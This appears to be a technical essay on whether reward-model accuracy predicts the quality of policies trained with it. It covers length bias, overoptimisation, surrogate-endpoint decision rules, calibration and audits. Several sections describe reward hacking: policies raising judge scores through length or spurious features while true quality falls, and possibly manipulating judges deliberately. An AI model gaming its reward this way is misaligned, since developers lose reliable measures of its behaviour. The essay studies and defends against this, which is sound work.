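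Disagreement among annotators can also flatten the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90–10 split in votes corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, but a 60–40 split corresponds to only 0.4. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, built a judge that estimates disagreement separately from quality, and it gave better results with both PPO and best-of-N. Flatter scores don't affect best-of-N, so part of the improvement must have come from better rankings.

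### Scattered and consistent errors

Accuracy counts every misranked pair once, regardless of the size or cause of the mistake. Suppose two judges each score an answer as its true quality plus an error, and the errors have the same standard deviation as quality. The first judge's error is random, while the second's is the answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the average. Length is unrelated to quality in the starting policy's answers. Both judges are then 75% accurate, and in best-of-16 both select answers whose quality is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

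The two judges differ once the policy can learn from their scores. The first judge's errors don't favor any habit that would raise scores on new prompts. The second judge rewards length on every prompt, so the policy can raise its scores by writing more. If training increases quality by 1 standard deviation and length by 3, the second judge's score rises by 4. If answers that long are tiresome to read, true quality may even fall. The spurious correctness that Lai and colleagues measured can have the same effect, because it also lets a policy earn rewards through an irrelevant feature.

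Length bias of this kind is common. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested a standard reward model on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with controlled style. The model chose correctly in 76.4% of pairs when the better answer was also longer and better formatted, in 61.7% when the styles matched, and in 33.6% when the worse answer had the more attractive style. The average of 57.3% hides this pattern. A developer can check for length bias by comparing the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs where people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The two would be similar if the errors were unrelated to length.

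Some of a judge's errors do little harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which outputs become more likely during reinforcement learning in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. An incorrect score usually does little damage if it is still below the policy's average score, because training discourages that output anyway. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also hardly matter.

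An error can even help if it gives a low score to a common but mediocre output. In their simulation, the best output had a true score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the policy was initially much more likely to produce the mediocre output, training on the true scores made it keep producing that output for a long time. Training on a judge that wrongly scored the mediocre output −1 led it directly to the best one. In a related experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for satisfying one constraint sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both taught it both.

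Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify accuracy so that it ignores a misranked pair if the judge scores the rejected output below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times, and used another reward model to measure true quality. The modified accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still a weak predictor. Every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from zero.

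### Better judges, penalties and early stopping

Developers can respond by training larger judges on more data, using a KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the judge was trained on, and stopping training before quality falls. If these measures work, much of the evidence that accurate judges train bad policies would reflect badly managed training.

Some evidence supports this. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so quality declined more slowly. They also found weak evidence that judges with the same validation loss (the prediction error on held-out pairs) were equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. RewardBench 2 gives further support. Malik and colleagues report there that the nine decent judges from the policy's own lineage all trained policies about as good as the version of the same model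 trained with DPO. This result is useful to the developer, but it doesn't strengthen the case for accuracy, because the nine judges differed widely in accuracy.

The evidence that a KL penalty helps is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so it worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

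Early stopping works only if the developer knows when to stop. The developer can't tell from the judge's score, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked, as it did in the run that Raychev and colleagues followed. The rule from Aouad and colleagues could suggest a limit in advance, but it gives only how fast the limit should grow, not its exact value. Stopping early is also the wrong response to a flat reward, which requires longer training.

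Duan and colleagues directly tested the effect of a better judge. They further trained Skywork, a strong reward model, with a method designed to reduce its reliance on irrelevant features, which raised its RewardBench accuracy only from 93.1% to 93.6%. They then used PPO to train two policies with each judge and tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks. The averages below are recalculated from the individual scores, because the published averages for the starting policies and the original judge don't match those scores.

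| Policy | Before PPO | Original judge | Modified judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

The modified judge did much better than the original with the first policy, but most of the gain came from two of the eight benchmarks. With the second policy, it did slightly worse. In a small human evaluation, two experts compared the first policy's answers before and after training with the modified judge. They preferred the trained policy's answers in 51% of comparisons and the starting policy's in 31%. The evaluation didn't include the policy trained with the original judge, so it can't show that reducing the bias caused the improvement.

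The same method reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on a smaller reward model. But judging by that model's other RM-Bench results, it still picked the better answer only about 36% of the time when the worse answer had the more attractive style. Removing most of the length bias did not make the judge reliable on the pairs where that bias had caused errors.

Developers still correct for length by hand. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a recent Skywork reward model but subtracts from its score a penalty that grows with the answer's length. This can counter a known bias but may leave others untouched. In the study of DPO and similar methods, a length correction did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

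Better policies could also undo some of the benefit of better judges. Gao and colleagues used policies with at most 6 billion parameters and considered them too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can.

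## Deciding whether to rely on a judge, and checking afterwards

A developer choosing a judge rarely has time to train and audit a policy on every candidate. They need to know when the existing evidence is good enough to act on, and when to pay for a full comparison. The decision has six steps:

1. Name the intervention class, for example replacing one reward model with another built from the same base model, with the same starting policy and PPO settings.
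2. Gather past training comparisons from that class, including those that went badly.
3. Estimate how well effects on the surrogate predicted effects on the true endpoint, correcting for noise.
4. Set the largest acceptable risk of adopting a change that makes the policy worse.
5. Adopt the change, drop it or test it, depending on that risk.
6. Audit a random sample of the changes that went ahead without a test.

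Netflix followed the first two steps when it wanted a quicker measure of whether product changes increase engagement. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), it selected 123 past A/B tests because they resembled the future tests it had in mind, such as tests of improvements to its recommendation algorithms. It used them to justify a new combined measure, which it has since calculated for 257 tests.

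Mistakes in these two steps can ruin the rest. Schultzberg simulated a company that pooled two kinds of change, with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, and got a pooled R² of 0.27. When the company applied the pooled relationship to the second kind, accepting a 5% risk, 10.6% of the changes it released did not help. If it had estimated the relationship for that kind alone, it would have needed a gain of 13.5 points in the judge's score to skip a test, so it would have tested everything.

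Past comparisons can also mislead if someone has filtered them. If a team measured the true endpoint only for changes that scored above average with the judge, the remaining scores may vary so little that subtracting the noise leaves a negative variance. A variance can't be negative, and the usual correction makes the surrogate look perfect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 1. Developers choosing judges are likely to have this problem, because they have little reason to train policies on judges that did badly in the agreement check.

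### The ship, test or drop rule

Schultzberg's rule starts from $x$, the measured gain in the judge's score, and gives the probability that the true effect is zero or negative:

$$P(\text{true effect}\le 0\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right),\qquad m(x)=\bar\beta+\frac{d_{ab}}{A}\,(x-\bar\alpha)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the predicted true effect and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the formula for the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest gain that keeps this probability within the accepted risk.

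In the customer support example, where R² is 0.6, each extra point on the judge's score adds 0.093 points to the predicted share of problems resolved, and $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.216 points. A 2-point gain in the judge's score therefore predicts a 0.19-point gain in the share of problems resolved, with a 19% risk that the change doesn't help.

A team that accepts a 10% risk ships any change with a gain above 2.94 points. It drops any change with a gain below −3.02 points, where the chance that the change would have helped is under 10%, and A/B tests the rest. This settles about a fifth of all changes without a test, with 14% shipped and 6% dropped. The table shows how these shares depend on the surrogate's quality and the accepted risk.

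| R² | Accepted risk | Ship above | Shipped | Dropped | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.92 points | 26.3% | 13.2% | 60.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even an excellent surrogate would leave this team testing more than half of its changes.

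The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Most shipped changes are further above it, so only 4.9% of them fail to help. Shipped changes will be closer to the threshold, and fail more often, if developers keep adjusting each change until it just passes, which is easy to do when the judge costs little to run.

The team also has to estimate the relationship from its own records. In simulations where teams accepted a 5% risk, the true failure rate among shipped changes exceeded 5% for a fifth of teams with 100 past changes and for 6% of teams with 400. The highest failure rate was 16.8%. Few developers will ever have 100 comparisons of policies trained on different judges.

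Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend checking how wrong the estimated relationship would have to be to change the decision. In the customer support example, a change with a gain of 3.5 points clears the threshold as long as R² is at least about 0.49. If the team can't rule out an R² of 0.4 from its past changes, it should run the test.

The rule depends only on whether an effect is positive, not on how large it is. A change that resolves slightly fewer problems counts the same as one that makes the assistant abusive. A developer should test every change for serious harms, whatever the judge's score.

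### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tested the full procedure on real data only once, using 183 Upworthy headline tests. A language model's clarity ratings barely predicted clicks (R² of 0.023). The threshold for shipping was higher than the largest possible gain, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test.

The analysis began with 4,873 of the archive's 32,487 experiments. Schultzberg removed experiments that had too few readers or were run while the website's randomisation was broken, and kept one comparison from each that remained. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times.

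Separating the headlines into ten classes did not help. Each class had only 9 to 27 comparisons, the highest R² was 0.15, and the data in every class were compatible with there being no relationship.

Testing everything was the right decision, but an easy one, because a headline that withholds the point of a story may get more clicks. The result is evidence that the rule can keep people from relying on an irrelevant judge. It doesn't show how well the rule would work with a judge of moderate quality, where mistakes are more likely.

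Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive to study language models as substitutes for human participants. The models' raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating them against human results closed the gap, but calibration requires human results from comparable changes. Persson and colleagues conclude that a new kind of change still has to be tested on people.

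### Why acting on the rule hides its failures

Before a team adopts the rule, it measures the true effect of every change. Afterwards, it measures only the changes it sends to a test, which in the customer support example are those with gains between −3.02 and 2.94 points on the judge's score. If larger gains stop helping customers, the team will have no data on those changes.

Schultzberg simulated this failure for a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, raising the judge's score by more than 2 points stopped adding benefit and began to reduce it, as in overoptimisation. The team still shipped about 19 changes per period, and about six of them (31%) did harm, compared with the promised 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to a test detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

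The remedy is to test a random sample of shipped changes anyway. When the team audited 40% of shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four periods, and went back to testing everything. This reduced harmful changes from 59 to 23 per simulation. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because the company can keep a small share of users on the old version and compare the two groups.

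A team has to randomly choose which changes to audit, because if it audits only the ones that look suspicious, it learns little about failures that look like success. Confirmatory trials serve the same purpose as these audits for drugs that regulators approve based on a surrogate endpoint, but regulators require a trial for each of these drugs instead of sampling.

The team should also decide in advance what result would make it stop relying on the judge. In the customer support example, shipped changes are expected to raise the share of resolved problems by 0.38 points on average. About nine audits would usually be enough to notice if the true average had fallen to zero.

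A developer who trains few policies can't rely on sampling in this way. If they adopt four new judges a year and audit each with 40% probability, there is a 13% chance that they audit none. They should audit every policy and randomly choose the outputs that people check. The sample should include plenty of outputs that the judge scored highly, since training pushes the policy towards these.

### Cheaper evidence about a new judge

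When the rule calls for a test, a developer can gather other evidence before paying for a full training run. The options differ in cost and in which part of the problem they address.

| Addition to judge-human agreement | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N pilot | Several outputs per prompt and an audit, but no training | Quality of the outputs the judge likes best, before the policy changes |
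| Short pilot run | Part of a training run for each judge, and an audit | Quality early in training |
| Agreement on the new policy's outputs | A pilot run and often more than 1,000 labels per policy | Whether the judge's errors have changed with the policy |
| Calibration to true outcomes | A few hundred expensive labels, then 50 to 200 for each new policy | Average quality of a policy that already exists |
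| Several proxies combined | A large archive that includes the slow outcome | Likely effect on that outcome |
| Prediction from existing policies | Several policies already trained from the same model, and a small set of scores | Likely behaviour of the policy before training |

A best-of-N pilot takes the least compute of any way to test what happens when someone optimises against the judge. Sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts produces 8,000 outputs, about 3% of the number that Yue and colleagues generated to train their tool-using model.

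Two earlier experiments let us compare best-of-N results with PPO results, although neither reports the correlation between them. In the study of personal preferences by Ma and colleagues, the six judges' best-of-16 scores correlate at 0.97 with the scores of the policies they trained. Best-of-16 identified the two judges that trained good policies, one of which had the lowest accuracy of the six. In RewardBench 2, the correlation is 0.85 for all 17 reward models but −0.54 without the three deliberately bad ones, mainly because of the models built from Llama Instruct. A best-of-N pilot is therefore a good way to reject a bad judge, but it may misrank decent judges whose lineages differ.

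A short training run can reveal problems that appear only once the policy changes. Its main weakness is that whichever judge does better early in training may do worse later. Auditing two or three checkpoints helps, because slowing improvement is a warning even if quality has not yet fallen. The run's outputs can also be used to check how well the judge agrees with humans on the new policy.

### Calibrating the judge to true outcomes

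Once a new policy exists, a developer can reduce the cost of auditing it by learning how the judge's scores relate to the true outcome. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, score every output with a cheap judge and a small random sample with an expensive assessor, which they call the oracle. They fit a function $f$ that predicts the oracle's score $Y$ from the judge's score $S$, and optionally from the length of the output. The estimate of average quality is

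$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i)+\frac1{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i-f^{(-i)}(S_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is the labelled sample and $f^{(-i)}$ is the function fitted without output $i$ and others in its group. The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it by the average error on the labelled outputs.

For each new policy, the developer labels another 50 to 200 outputs and checks whether $Y-f(S)$ averages to zero. If it doesn't, the old calibration no longer applies. A zero average is a weaker requirement than Prentice's capture criterion, because errors on different outputs can cancel.

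Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of Llama models, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the oracle. The uncalibrated judge already ranked 91% of pairs of policies correctly, and calibration with length raised this to 94%. Calibration improved the confidence intervals more. The 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the oracle's average, whereas about 95% of those from the calibrated method did.

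One version was told to be unhelpful. The calibrated judge still ranked it last but overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the audit detected this error. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If $Y-f(S)$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, an audit with 100 labels will usually detect an average error of 0.06 but miss one of 0.02.

The oracle was another language model, so the experiment is not evidence that the method recovers human judgments. The five policies also had not been trained on the judge, and such training would have given them more opportunity to exploit its errors.

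Calibration can also fail when the judge's accuracy has not changed. An output that the judge passes is more likely to be good if it comes from a better policy, so the old $f$ underestimates that policy. In a separate experiment, the estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration sample was positive, compared with about 51% of the test items. The Rogan and Gladen correction was almost unaffected by this mismatch, but its confidence intervals were nine times as wide as calibration's when the two samples matched. Labelling outputs from the new policy and refitting $f$ avoids both the bias and the wide intervals.

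### Combining several proxies

Some outcomes take too long to measure, such as whether customers return a product within 30 days. Economists often combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, a method from Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes it, the index is the expected long-term outcome given the early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$:

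$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

For a shopping assistant, $S$ could include the judge's score, complaints and whether the customer asked the same question again. The developer learns $\mu$ from past customers whose returns are known, then compares its average under the old and new policies. The comparison is valid if the experiment assigns customers at random, $S$ captures the new policy's whole effect on returns, and the relationship between $S$ and returns is the same as in the past.

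Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested a simple surrogate index at Netflix that used the first 14 days of data to predict effects at 63 days. Its statistical conclusions matched those from the 63-day data about 95% of the time. Of the changes that qualified for launch based on the index, 79% also qualified based on the 63-day data, but the index identified only 65% of all the changes that qualified based on the 63-day data.

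Netflix's surrogate was an earlier measurement of the outcome itself, which makes it a much closer substitute for the outcome than a judge's score is. The equivalent for a developer using a judge would be to run the full audit on an early checkpoint. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, warns that such early measurements may work poorly for new products or radical changes. A developer should be similarly cautious when switching to an unfamiliar kind of judge.

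Combining proxies can be better than optimising any one of them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from a surrogate index, which combines proxies, became indistinguishable after the first month from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Optimising decisions directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

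Adding measurements does not remove every bias. If an unmeasured characteristic, such as a customer's enthusiasm for the product, affects both early engagement and later loyalty, the index can overstate the long-term benefit or even give it the wrong sign, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

### Predicting the policy before training it

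Developers who have already trained policies on several judges may be able to preview a new one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, combine existing policies $\pi_k$ that all started from the same model:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\sum_k\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

Each ratio shows which outputs became more likely when policy $k$ trained on its own judge. The weights $\alpha_k$ come from a regression that uses these ratios to predict the new judge's scores on a small set of outputs. This can work because, as in DPO, the logarithm of each ratio acts as a reward. If the new judge's scores are a weighted sum of the old judges' scores, the combination gives the best policy for the new judge. In practice, the method applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation.

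In one test, combining five policies trained on smaller Skywork reward models predicted the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter one. The combined policy improved as much on the larger model's scores as the policy trained on that model, and it behaved more like the trained policy than a second training run did.

Predictions for unrelated judges were less reliable, but a coverage score, the regression's R² on held-out outputs, helped identify the bad predictions. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Of the 23 predictions with better coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

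People can audit the combined policy's answers to prompts before anyone trains on the new judge. However, the language models in these experiments had only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects. A rare output that the new judge greatly overrates would probably be missing from the small set used for the regression. PoEM is therefore more useful for learning which ordinary behaviours a judge reinforces than for ruling out overoptimisation.

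### Three levels of evidence and a reporting form

Bujkiewicz and colleagues wrote their recommendations for a task force of ISPOR, a society for research on health economics and outcomes. They describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate, which a developer can adapt to a judge:

| Level | In medicine | For a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Plausibility | Knowledge of the disease and treatment gives a reason to expect the surrogate to work | The judge can see what matters, and a policy has no obvious way to please it without improving |
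| 2. Individual association | Patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes | Outputs with better verdicts are better according to careful assessors |
| 1. Trial-level association | Treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome | Across training comparisons, differences in the surrogate predict differences in audited behaviour |

Level 1 is the strongest evidence. Plausibility is normally necessary but never sufficient, and good data showing no relationship override it. Judge-human agreement is level 2 evidence, and Bujkiewicz and colleagues warn that predictions based only on level 2 are particularly vulnerable to the surrogate paradox.

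The form below applies these levels to Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the nine judges that Frick and colleagues compared. It is filled in as if someone were deciding whether to replace Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with Athene-RM-70B before anyone had voted on either policy. The trial-level figures are new calculations from the experiment's other seven judges.

| Field | Entry for Athene-RM-70B |
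|---|---|
| Claim | Compared with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, training on this judge will produce answers that Chatbot Arena users prefer when they first read them |
| Intervention class | Reward models that choose training pairs for DPO from 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Plausibility (level 3) | The judge scores answers from the unchanged starting policy, and the votes used to check it come from the same website as the outcome. It may reward style or length more than substance |
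| Output-level evidence (level 2) | Matches 66.6% of human votes on other models' answers, against 62.4% for the alternative. Choosing the longer answer matches 59.8% |
| Trial-level evidence (level 1) | Seven judges with one policy each; correlation of 0.68 between accuracy and Arena score. Predicted advantage of 18 Arena points, 95% interval −34 to +70 |
| Accepted risk and threshold | At 10% risk, the judge must be 8.9 percentage points more accurate. The difference is 4.2 |
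| Decision | Train both policies and let people compare them |
| Outside the claim | PPO, honesty, factual accuracy and users unlike those of Chatbot Arena |
| Interests | Frick and several co-authors helped to build the judge |
| Audit | Repeat the vote with new users and another training run, and have assessors check factual claims |

The calculation gives Athene-RM-70B about an 80% chance of training the better policy. That is a good reason to try it first, but it leaves about a 20% chance of being wrong, which is too high to skip the comparison if the accepted risk is 10%. When people voted, its policy finished 40 points ahead, so the calculation had favored the right judge.

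Most teams would have nothing to enter in the trial-level row, and they should write "none" there instead of repeating the agreement figure. In medicine too, Bujkiewicz and colleagues note in their summary that few submissions to the bodies that decide on funding include rigorous validation of their surrogates, although the methods exist.

### A team with five past runs

Five training comparisons are too few to estimate a useful threshold. A correlation of 0.9 between five pairs of effects has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. Even if the more accurate judge trained the better policy in all five comparisons, the 95% lower confidence bound on how often this happens would be only 55%. This bound assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if they all reuse one baseline policy.

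Vaccine researchers had a similar problem when they tested whether effects on antibody levels predicted protection against illness. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2025) used data from five large COVID-19 vaccine trials. They split one trial by stage, which gave six units for the main analysis. For one antibody measure, the estimated correlation was 0.33, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.83. The best measure, which accounted for the virus variants in circulation, had an estimated correlation of 0.77, but its interval was still wide, from 0.12 to 0.91.

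They then examined what kind of extra data would help. Quartering the variance of the estimates within each trial barely narrowed the second interval, to between 0.18 and 0.87. Copying each unit four times, to simulate 24 trials, narrowed it to between 0.62 and 0.85. The copies are not new evidence, but they show that a team with five comparisons should usually spend any further money on more training runs rather than on more labels for the old ones.

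Until then, the team can use the judge to decide which candidate to train first, because a wrong guess wastes time but does not release a bad policy. It can also reject a judge whose policy was clearly harmful in an audit. The team should report all five results, give the interval for any correlation, and continue to audit every policy before release. If four of the five comparisons favoured the more accurate judge, the team could responsibly claim: "In four of five comparisons using PPO from this starting model, the more accurate judge trained the policy with fewer false product claims. We do not yet know how large a difference in accuracy would allow us to skip the audit."
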